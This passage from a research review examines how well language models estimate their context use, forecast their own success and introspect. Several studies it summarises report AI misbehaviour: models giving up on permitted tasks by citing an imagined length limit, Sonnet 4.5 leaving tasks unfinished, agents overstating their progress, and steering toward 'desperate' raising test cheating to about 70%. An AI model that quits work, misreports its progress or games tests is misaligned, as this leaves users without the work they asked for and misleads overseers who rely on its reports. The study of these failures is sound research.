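For longer inputs, the models kept producing the same estimates, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates tended to be too low, and GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the three. If the models were using an internal running count, their estimates should rise gradually with input length. The repetition suggests that they were producing familiar numbers instead, which Shao and colleagues suspect came from token counts in the training data. The activations could still contain a better count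 that the estimates don't reflect.

The researchers also inserted the correct count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the input. This improved the estimates, especially when the count was close to the end. The models could have taken the number from the text and added a guess for the rest, so the improvement doesn't show that they had become better at sensing length.

Models can, however, act on a count they have read. In another experiment, every tool result included the current size of the context, and Sonnet 4.6 received one added instruction to shorten the context whenever it exceeded a threshold of 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens. The model shortened its context later when the threshold was higher. Shao and colleagues' agents also received a reminder to edit their context 2,048 tokens before the limit, so they did not have to rely on their own estimates.

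### Which models receive a running count

Anthropic's post *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced Sonnet 4.5's "built-in context awareness." Anthropic's documentation describes this feature as text that the company's servers insert into the conversation, not as an internal gauge. The system prompt, which comes before the user's first message, includes the total budget of 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, such as running a program, the servers add a line with updated figures, for example 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining.

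Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only Claude models that receive these lines. If one of them starts to hurry near the limit, it may be responding to the numbers in the lines. The same behaviour in a model that received no such numbers would be better evidence of an internal estimate.

Many newer Claude models can receive a different countdown. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, developers can set an advisory number of tokens for a task, and the servers then show the model how many remain. In the documentation's example, a model starts a security check with 100,000 tokens. It generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results, which leaves 81,000.

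That countdown does not measure how full the window is. If the servers summarise earlier conversation during a task to free up space, the window becomes emptier but the budget doesn't go back up. A model could therefore finish early because its budget is nearly gone, even with plenty of room left in its window.

### "Context anxiety"

The best-known report of hurried behaviour concerns Sonnet 4.5, which receives the running count. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes adapting the company's software-engineering agent, Devin, to the model. As Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit, it began summarising its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished while it still had plenty of room, which Cognition called "context anxiety". Reminders at the start of the prompt did not stop this, so the engineers added more at the end.

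A different change made Sonnet 4.5 behave normally. The engineers turned on a test version with a million-token window but capped the model's use at 200,000 tokens.

This amounted to an informal experiment on $W$, because the engineers changed the available window but not the amount the model could use. Unless the test version was a differently trained model, the change in behaviour must have come from something in the input. The inserted budget is the likely cause, because Anthropic's documentation describes it as matching the available window. After 150,000 tokens, the budget would have shown 850,000 left instead of 50,000.

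Cognition also reports that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that these wrong estimates were very precise. A model can write 47,312 as easily as "about 50,000", so the precision is not evidence of careful counting. It is harder to explain why the estimates were too low. The model receives new counts only after tool calls, but repeating an old count would make it overestimate what was left, because it would have used more tokens since.

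One possible explanation is that Anthropic's servers remove Sonnet 4.5's earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to a new user message. An old count would then include tokens that no longer take up space in the context window. Cognition gave no figures for the errors, so it is hard to tell whether this could explain them.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross et al., 2026) studied context anxiety more systematically, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $d$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^d - 1$ moves, so 12 discs need 4,095. A panel of language models checked the reasoning of six models for statements that the task was too long for them. The researchers attributed a failure to anxiety if the model gave up for this reason, and to lack of ability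 if it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

| Model | Share of failures attributed to anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report, rarely gave up on the puzzle, while Sonnet 3.7, which receives no running count, usually did. "Context anxiety" therefore seems to cover two behaviours. In Devin, Sonnet 4.5 probably reacted to a limit it had read, whereas in the puzzle Sonnet 3.7 claimed to be near a limit without a count to base this on. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better on the puzzle because it could read that it had 200,000 tokens, or because it is a more capable model.

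Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. At ten tokens per move, a list of 4,095 moves takes about 41,000 tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues give typical limits of 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. The list fits within that range, but a 60,000-token limit would leave the model little room to work out the moves first.

Igbinedion and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same number of discs. When the reasoning showed anxiety, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower and correct answers were 54% longer. Models overestimated their token use by about 24% in attempts with anxiety and underestimated it by about 19% in the others. The researchers conclude that overestimating the length of a task leads models to give up.

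The experiment can't establish that order of events, because the researchers asked for the estimates only after the models had finished. Anxiety may not have caused the lower accuracy either. A model whose solution is going badly will tend to write more, and may then mention that it is running out of room. This would produce longer and less accurate answers even if the worry did no harm.

The researchers then trained gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions whose reasoning showed no anxiety. The training puzzles had even numbers of discs and the test puzzles had odd numbers. On seven-disc puzzles, the detected rate of anxiety fell from 0.63 to 0.34. On five-disc puzzles, the model solved 25 of 30, up from 23. A control model trained on all correct solutions, including those that showed anxiety, solved 14.

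Training on text without such statements would make a model write fewer of them. But the trained model also kept working for longer, writing up to 38,000 tokens even when it failed. So giving up seems to be partly a habit that training can change. The model could not have learned $W$ from the training examples, because they contained no new information about its limit.

### Forecasting tokens and time

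A model that receives an exact count still has to forecast $r$. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on four kinds of task: solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, fixing software and managing a warehouse. They recorded each attempt without a budget limit, then replayed its beginning to the same model and asked how much more the model would need. The model could give a range or say that it could not succeed within the budget. Because the prompt included the amount used so far, the test measured forecasting, not whether a model could sense how full its context was.

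On all four kinds of task, all five models more often underestimated than overestimated how much they still needed. On software problems, the true amount fell within the predicted range 44.3% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.5% for Qwen3 235B. In attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

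The models in *BAGEN* underestimated how much they needed, which would make them continue for too long. The error in Cognition's report would have the opposite effect, because Sonnet 4.5 underestimated the space it had left and so would stop too early.

Simple arithmetic can reproduce some of these forecasts. If a model has spent an amount $C$ in $k$ of $T$ turns, and continues at the same rate, it will spend a further

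$$\frac{C}{k}\,T - C$$

The formula assumes that average use per turn stays the same, so if 30 units are spent after 3 of 12 turns, it forecasts 90 more. In the warehouse task, the models usually predicted their storage use more accurately than this formula did, especially early on. For money, the formula was often just as accurate.

Training improved the forecasts unevenly. Fine-tuning on examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy at judging whether a task was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the model already had the ability. But 25.5% is well below what guessing would score on a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, so training may mostly have corrected a strong tendency to give one answer. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, the predicted ranges contained the true amount at most 47% of the time. The forecasts were still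 useful, since stopping whenever a model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Time is harder to estimate than token count because the text doesn't record it. The same 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the tasks.

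| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3 7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 could tell longer tasks from shorter ones to some extent, but it probably judged by their descriptions. Garikaparthi tested this with 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder took less time. In one pair, writing a program labelled "hard" took 9.4 seconds and solving a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only 2 of the 11 pairs, which suggests that it relied on apparent difficulty. The sample is small, though, and GPT-4o got about half of the pairs right.

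Time estimates made after finishing the task weren't much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken about 8. This is weak evidence about whether models track tokens, because a finished answer contains every token the model wrote but no record of how long it took to write them.

### Window fullness in the activations

The closest published evidence from activations comes from a study of emotion, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt a particular emotion. They used the average activations to derive a direction for each of 171 emotion words, which they could then measure in other text.

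In one of their examples, a model working in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote in its reasoning "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient". At this point, its activations moved towards the "desperate" direction, and the "happy" direction, which had been active shortly before, weakened.

The transcript shows that the "desperate" direction can respond when Sonnet 4.5 reasons about using up its tokens. It does not show that the direction, or anything else in the model, tracks how full the window is, because the token count was already in the text and the model needs only to understand what it implies. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions also respond to other numbers, such as the dose in a message from someone who has taken Tylenol for back pain.

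It is also unclear how full the window was. A context of 501,000 tokens would not fit in a 200,000-token window and would fill only half of a million-token one. One transcript is not enough to establish how often this happens, particularly because the researchers chose their examples from transcripts in which the emotion directions were especially active.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 along the "desperate" direction while it attempted programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model cheated on the tests about 5% of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with strong steering towards it. The direction could therefore contribute to the shortcuts that Cognition observed, but the steering experiments did not involve token budgets.

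Editing the Claude Code transcript would help show what the direction responds to. Researchers could replace "501k" with "51k" without changing the earlier text, or keep the sentence and remove most of the earlier text. If only the first edit had an effect, the direction would be responding to the stated number rather than the length of the context.

No published study appears to have trained a probe to predict how full a model's context window is. Researchers have probed for the length of a response so far, the length still to come and the space left on a line of text, but none of these is measured relative to the window's limit.

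The missing experiment would need to give a model the same text with different stated limits. If every example came from a model with a 200,000-token window, fullness would just be $n$ divided by 200,000, and a probe could predict it perfectly from position alone. With different limits, a probe for fullness should read 75% at 150,000 tokens when the stated limit is 200,000, and 15% when it is a million. Researchers could then change the activations along the probe's direction, without changing the text, and see whether the model starts to wrap up early.

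## How accurate are models' reports of what they can do?

Before giving a task to a model, a user can ask the model whether it will succeed. Most current models overstate their success rates, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points, but they rank tasks by likelihood of success somewhat better than chance. Ranking and calibration are separate skills, so the answers can help the user choose between tasks even if the stated chances are all too high.

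### Describing behaviour learned in training

The best-known accurate self-reports concern habits rather than abilities. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it to them. Models trained to make risky choices gave answers such as "Risk-seeking" when asked how they choose between two lotteries, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example from Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

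Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models and measured how often the models' answers matched the trained behaviour (*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, 2025).

| Trained behaviour | Model | Example question | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a gamble to a sure payment | Gemma 2 9B | Which do you prefer: risk or safety? | 100% |
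| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82–85% |
| Getting a user to say a certain word | Gemma 2 27B | What word do you want the user to say? | 56–72% |

The ranges cover two kinds of fine-tuning and, for the word game, two target words. A very small change to one layer worked about as well as changes throughout the network, except in the word game, where it did slightly worse. Adding one fixed direction to the activations also reproduced most of the effect. But when the researchers applied the direction for gambling to questions about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of answers matched, so altering a model is not enough by itself to produce accurate answers.

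These reports may still require very little self-knowledge. A change that makes a model favour the risky option in a lottery could also make it favour the word "risk" when someone asks about its preferences. Many of the questions also required only a one-word or numerical answer, and the training had made each behaviour strong and consistent.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes a harder test by Plunkett and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which might, for example, set how much price matters compared with size. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

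### Describing ordinary behaviour

Models are much worse at describing behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how their behaviour would vary across the conditions of nine evaluations. In a sycophancy test, for instance, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject. The average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.04 when the models saw just a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

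One of the nine evaluations measured capability:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's actual results |
|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| Model's report about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.10 |
| Model's prediction about itself, after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
| Model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
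| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' actual results | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour hardly better than asking it about AI in general. Other models' predictions about themselves were a better guide to its behaviour, though part of their advantage must come from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own particular behaviour.

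For capability, this is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so even perfect self-knowledge could have added very little. Models differed much more on two tests of whether agents follow a policy. On those tests, a model's predictions about itself were more accurate than predictions about AI in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02), but other models' predictions about themselves matched its behavior about as well.

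The clearest effect of asking models about themselves was that their predictions became more favourable. For harmful behaviours, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

### Forecasting success

Some models' forecasts of their own success are almost exactly right on average. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked 12 models about their confidence, ability or effort, and compared the resulting forecasts with their accuracy. On a standard set of questions, the GPT model's forecasts based on ability were 0.4 percentage points too high, and Claude's forecasts based on confidence were 2.5 points too low.

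On a harder set, however, the GPT model's accuracy fell more than its ability estimates did, leaving the estimates 43 points too high. The close match on standard questions therefore doesn't show that the model could judge its own limits, because a model that always gives a fairly high estimate will be about right whenever its success rate is fairly high.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt each task. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. All the models still overestimated their success rates, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning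 model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

The same combination appears in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability for each one and then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or the statement was faulty.

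| Stated chance | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model resolved nine open conjectures, but its forecasts implied that it would resolve about 54. Giving every conjecture a 50% chance would have been more accurate. The forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 23.5% of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7.1% of the rest, so the ranking could have helped a mathematician with limited computing time choose which conjectures to try first.

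With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. Five of the nine came from two groups of linked problems, so they were not independent. The size of the overconfidence also depends partly on the use of the model's own estimates to choose the conjectures. If those estimates were noisy, the list would have included conjectures the model overrated and left out ones it underrated. A list chosen by someone else might have shown less overconfidence.

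### Before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their chances better once they have done some of the work, using 100 difficult software problems from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch.

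| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

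All three models ranked the tasks slightly more accurately before the attempt than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the problem is. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on an exact setting name it might not find. After seeing a neat patch, it gave 82%, and the patch failed. But none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. There is good evidence that reviewing the patch didn't help much, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

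Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, they fell by the same amount on good and bad patches, so they became more realistic but ranked the patches no better. Rescaling the original estimates made them more realistic still, reducing the calibration error to 0.01, though giving every task a 35% chance would achieve the same. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, which would improve the ranking, but 100 tasks were too few to confirm this.

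Estimates made during the work also changed without becoming much more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked ten models for an estimate after every step of 499 somewhat easier software problems. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Their ranking of the problems improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, then got worse as they slowly gained confidence on problems they would fail. Only four of the ten models ranked the problems significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The results may differ from Kaddour and colleagues'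 because Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues questioned a copy watching it. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different models and problems.

Models judge their performance more accurately after a task than before it when they can see the result. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models carry out 100 household tasks in a simulated home. Before, during and after each task, the model reported which requirements it had met or would meet, and how confident it was. In about half of the attempts, the simulator caused at least one mishap, such as making the model drop an object.

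Before starting, the models generally expected almost complete success. All eight judged the outcome more accurately after the task than before it, though most still claimed to have achieved more than they had. Hindsight was more useful here than in the software experiments, perhaps because a model can check whether a key is on the table, whereas the success of a software patch depends on tests that the reviewer can't see.

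The models judged their current progress less accurately as the tasks went on. In the late stages, they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. One model was supposed to eat bread, ate an aubergine instead, and was 96% confident that it had made progress. Another accidentally dropped its bread, noticed that its hand was empty, and concluded that it had eaten the bread. When a model wrongly reported progress but kept its forecast of the final result, its confidence in that forecast tended to rise.

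The models' confidence still distinguished correct from incorrect forecasts before the task (AUROC 0.72 to 0.87) and correct from incorrect judgements afterwards (AUROC 0.69 to 0.86). These figures are not directly comparable with those for software, because Yang and colleagues count a model as correct when it is confident it has failed and it has in fact failed. Their measure therefore doesn't show how well the models separated tasks they would complete from tasks they wouldn't.

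### Choosing which tasks to attempt

A stated probability costs a model nothing, so researchers have also looked at what models choose when failure has a price. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Half of the tasks were ones the model could solve. If it accepts a share $h$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $f$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

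$$\tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

A model that accepts every task earns nothing on average, while one that accepts only the tasks it can solve earns 50 cents per contract. A model can earn more without getting better at ranking tasks. Suppose it accepts 95% of the tasks it can solve and 85% of the others. It then earns 5 cents per contract. If it keeps the same ranking but becomes stricter, it might accept 70% and 30%, and earn 20 cents.

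After a few contracts, with its earlier results still in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and roughly broke even. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even though they could do only half of the tasks.

The choices closely followed the stated probabilities. For each model, the researchers found a threshold above which it nearly always accepted and below which it nearly always declined. If a model has $w$ dollars and values them at $u(w)$, it should be indifferent at the threshold probability $p$ where

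$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

For a model that maximizes average profit, the threshold $p$ is 50%. The actual thresholds were higher, which indicates that the models avoided risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on probabilities that were too high. But the prompt required the model to write its probability immediately before its decision, so the model could have based the decision on the written number. Asking for the decision alone would better test whether the same estimate guides the choice.

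The contracts also can't show that a model knows its own particular limits. The solvable tasks were ones that every tested model had solved, and the unsolvable tasks were ones that every model had failed. A model that knew only which tasks are hard for language models in general could have made perfect choices.

Models do worse when asked to find their own weak spots. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. The request is awkward because a model that can write the correct answer can usually also recognise it, but none of the models pointed this out.

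### Guessing instead of declining

Factual questions offer a simpler choice, between answering and admitting ignorance. When GPT-4o had the option to decline, it turned down more than half of the questions but chose them poorly. More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's misses in which it gave a wrong answer:

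$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

This is effectively a guessing rate, and it differs enormously between current models.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
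| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The figure for Astra is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Those for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The others are from its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. On that page, Fable's accuracy is 79% and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is 67. This implies that Fable answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, or 57% of the questions it didn't get right.

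Fable answered about 91% of the questions and got about 87% of those right, so its guessing rate of 57% doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. It had the highest net score of any model despite guessing often.

A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate mainly reflects how sure a model has to be before it answers. Testing whether it declines the right questions would also require knowing how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

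Guessing can also be a sensible response to how people score models. If only correct answers count, a model should always guess. Under the net score, it should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A model that represents its own limits accurately could therefore still have a high guessing rate because its training rewarded guessing.

### Do more capable models judge themselves better?

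More capable models are often less overconfident, but some of this improvement doesn't come from better self-assessment. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked GLM-5.2, a large open model, and two models with 9 billion parameters to forecast their success on 100 computer tasks. They then measured success over 32 attempts at each task. Adding the overconfidence they report to each model's success rate gives its approximate average forecast:

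| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |

GLM-5.2 looks better calibrated than Qwen3.5-9B mainly because it succeeds more often. Their success rates differ by 31 points, but their forecasts differ by only 9. On one task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

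Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on computer tasks. The training seems to have reduced overconfidence by 16 points, but 13 of those came from a higher success rate and only about 3 from lower forecasts.

GLM-5.2 was also better at picking out successful attempts afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues had each model pick the best of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each task. Random picks would succeed 42.0% of the time and perfect picks 85.0%. GLM-5.2's picks succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for Qwen3.5-9B judging its own attempts. GLM-5.2 may have done better partly because it is more capable at the tasks themselves.

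Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models assess themselves better. In Barkan and colleagues' Python experiment, the more capable Claude models ranked tasks better and were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In Yang and colleagues' simulated home, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged their own progress better than Sol and Sonnet, the higher-tier models from the same companies. Terra and Haiku also performed the tasks better, so better self-assessment still accompanied greater ability at these tasks.

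Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable improvement in self-knowledge in frontier models, and any gains in prediction applied equally to AI assistants in general. In a small example from *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 4B was better calibrated than Qwen3 1.7B and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but worse at ranking seven capabilities by how good it was at each.

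Training can quickly change how often a model guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's guessing rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Stated probabilities are also easy to correct without changing the model. When Yang and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each model's confidence, the calibration error of forecasts made before a task fell from 14–55 percentage points to 7–13. Like other rescaling, this did not improve how the forecasts ranked tasks by likelihood of success.

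Improving the ranking requires the model to learn something about which tasks it can do. Kadavath and colleagues and Cacioli both did this on trivia by training models on their own successes and failures. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before training. The gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

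## Do models' reports about themselves come from their internal states?

A model can describe itself accurately just because its training text described language models, or because a task's wording shows how hard the task is. Researchers have therefore set criteria for counting a report as introspective and tested models against them, mostly by changing the models' activations.

### Criteria for introspection

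*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it depends on the state it describes. The third condition, internality, excludes reports that a model bases on reading its own output. For example, a model steered towards a topic may infer its state after a few sentences because its output keeps returning to that topic.

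The fourth condition, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent the fact that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin its answer with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that word is now the most likely. The report is correct and depends on the internal state, but the model did not represent the fact that it was in that state before it finished the sentence.

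Lindsey did not show directly that any model meets this last condition. Lindsey instead asked questions that need an extra step, such as whether the model detects an unexpected thought. An impulse to write "love" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes" to that question.

Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings changed when researchers swapped the activation just after the answer. These ratings meet the conditions of grounding and internality. It is less clear that they meet the fourth condition, because the swapped signal might represent how well the answer fits the question rather than the model's own confidence.

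### Knowing more than an outside observer

If a model has privileged access to its own states, it should predict its own behaviour better than an observer who has seen plenty of that behaviour. Binder and colleagues tested this by training a second model on the first model's behaviour. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), the first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did.

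Singh and colleagues point out that this ability came from fine-tuning, and that the model might be simulating itself. For instance, a model could predict whether its answer to a question would be an even number by working out the answer and checking. Another model with different weights might get a different answer, so the first model has an advantage in predicting itself, but it doesn't need a representation of its own state to use that advantage.

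Song and colleagues tested models' judgements about language and found no comparable advantage. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes the result as showing that similarity between models largely explained why a model's reports seemed to match its own knowledge. The same problem affects probes for correctness, because two models that fail on the same questions can predict each other's failures. Song and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict that of Binder and colleagues, who studied a different ability and had trained their models for the task.

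An observer can sometimes predict a model's report about itself from the input alone. Ji-An and colleagues labeled sentences using Llama 3.1 8B's activations, showed the model these examples, and asked it to label new sentences. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations. But the sentences described actions, and one set of labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations. With those labels, the model could have inferred from the examples that the task was about ethics.

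Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on shuffled ethical labels. The probe's output still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This result removes the reason for thinking that the original task required access to the activations. It doesn't prove that the model lacks such access, because the model may be able to report some directions but not an arbitrary one.

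They found a similar shortcut in a study of conflicting beliefs. The models had to predict how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt said it was Rome. Classifiers given only the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifiers scored 57% and 50% on the two versions of the task, and the model scored 48% and 42%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, which were trained on up to 450 examples, while the model had 30 in its prompt.

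### Injecting a concept

Lindsey avoided input shortcuts by adding a concept to the activations and nowhere else. The first step is to record the activation $a_c$ just before the model replies to "Tell me about $c$", where $c$ is a word such as "dust". Subtracting the average activation $\bar{a}$ for many other words leaves a direction for the concept:

$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}$$

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a multiple of $v_c$ to one layer, from just before the question through the end of the reply. Control trials used the same text without an injection.

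A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept and reported the thought before using the word. The last requirement matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". None of the commercial Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Lindsey also tested versions trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of those often gave false alarms.

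Most trials failed, in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Under strong injections, it wrote about the concept instead of reporting an injection. With "vegetables", for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model began to deny an injection, used the word mid-sentence, and only then reported that something was odd, so this reply fails the internality condition.

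The prompt also helped the model by explaining what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

### Does the model just say yes?

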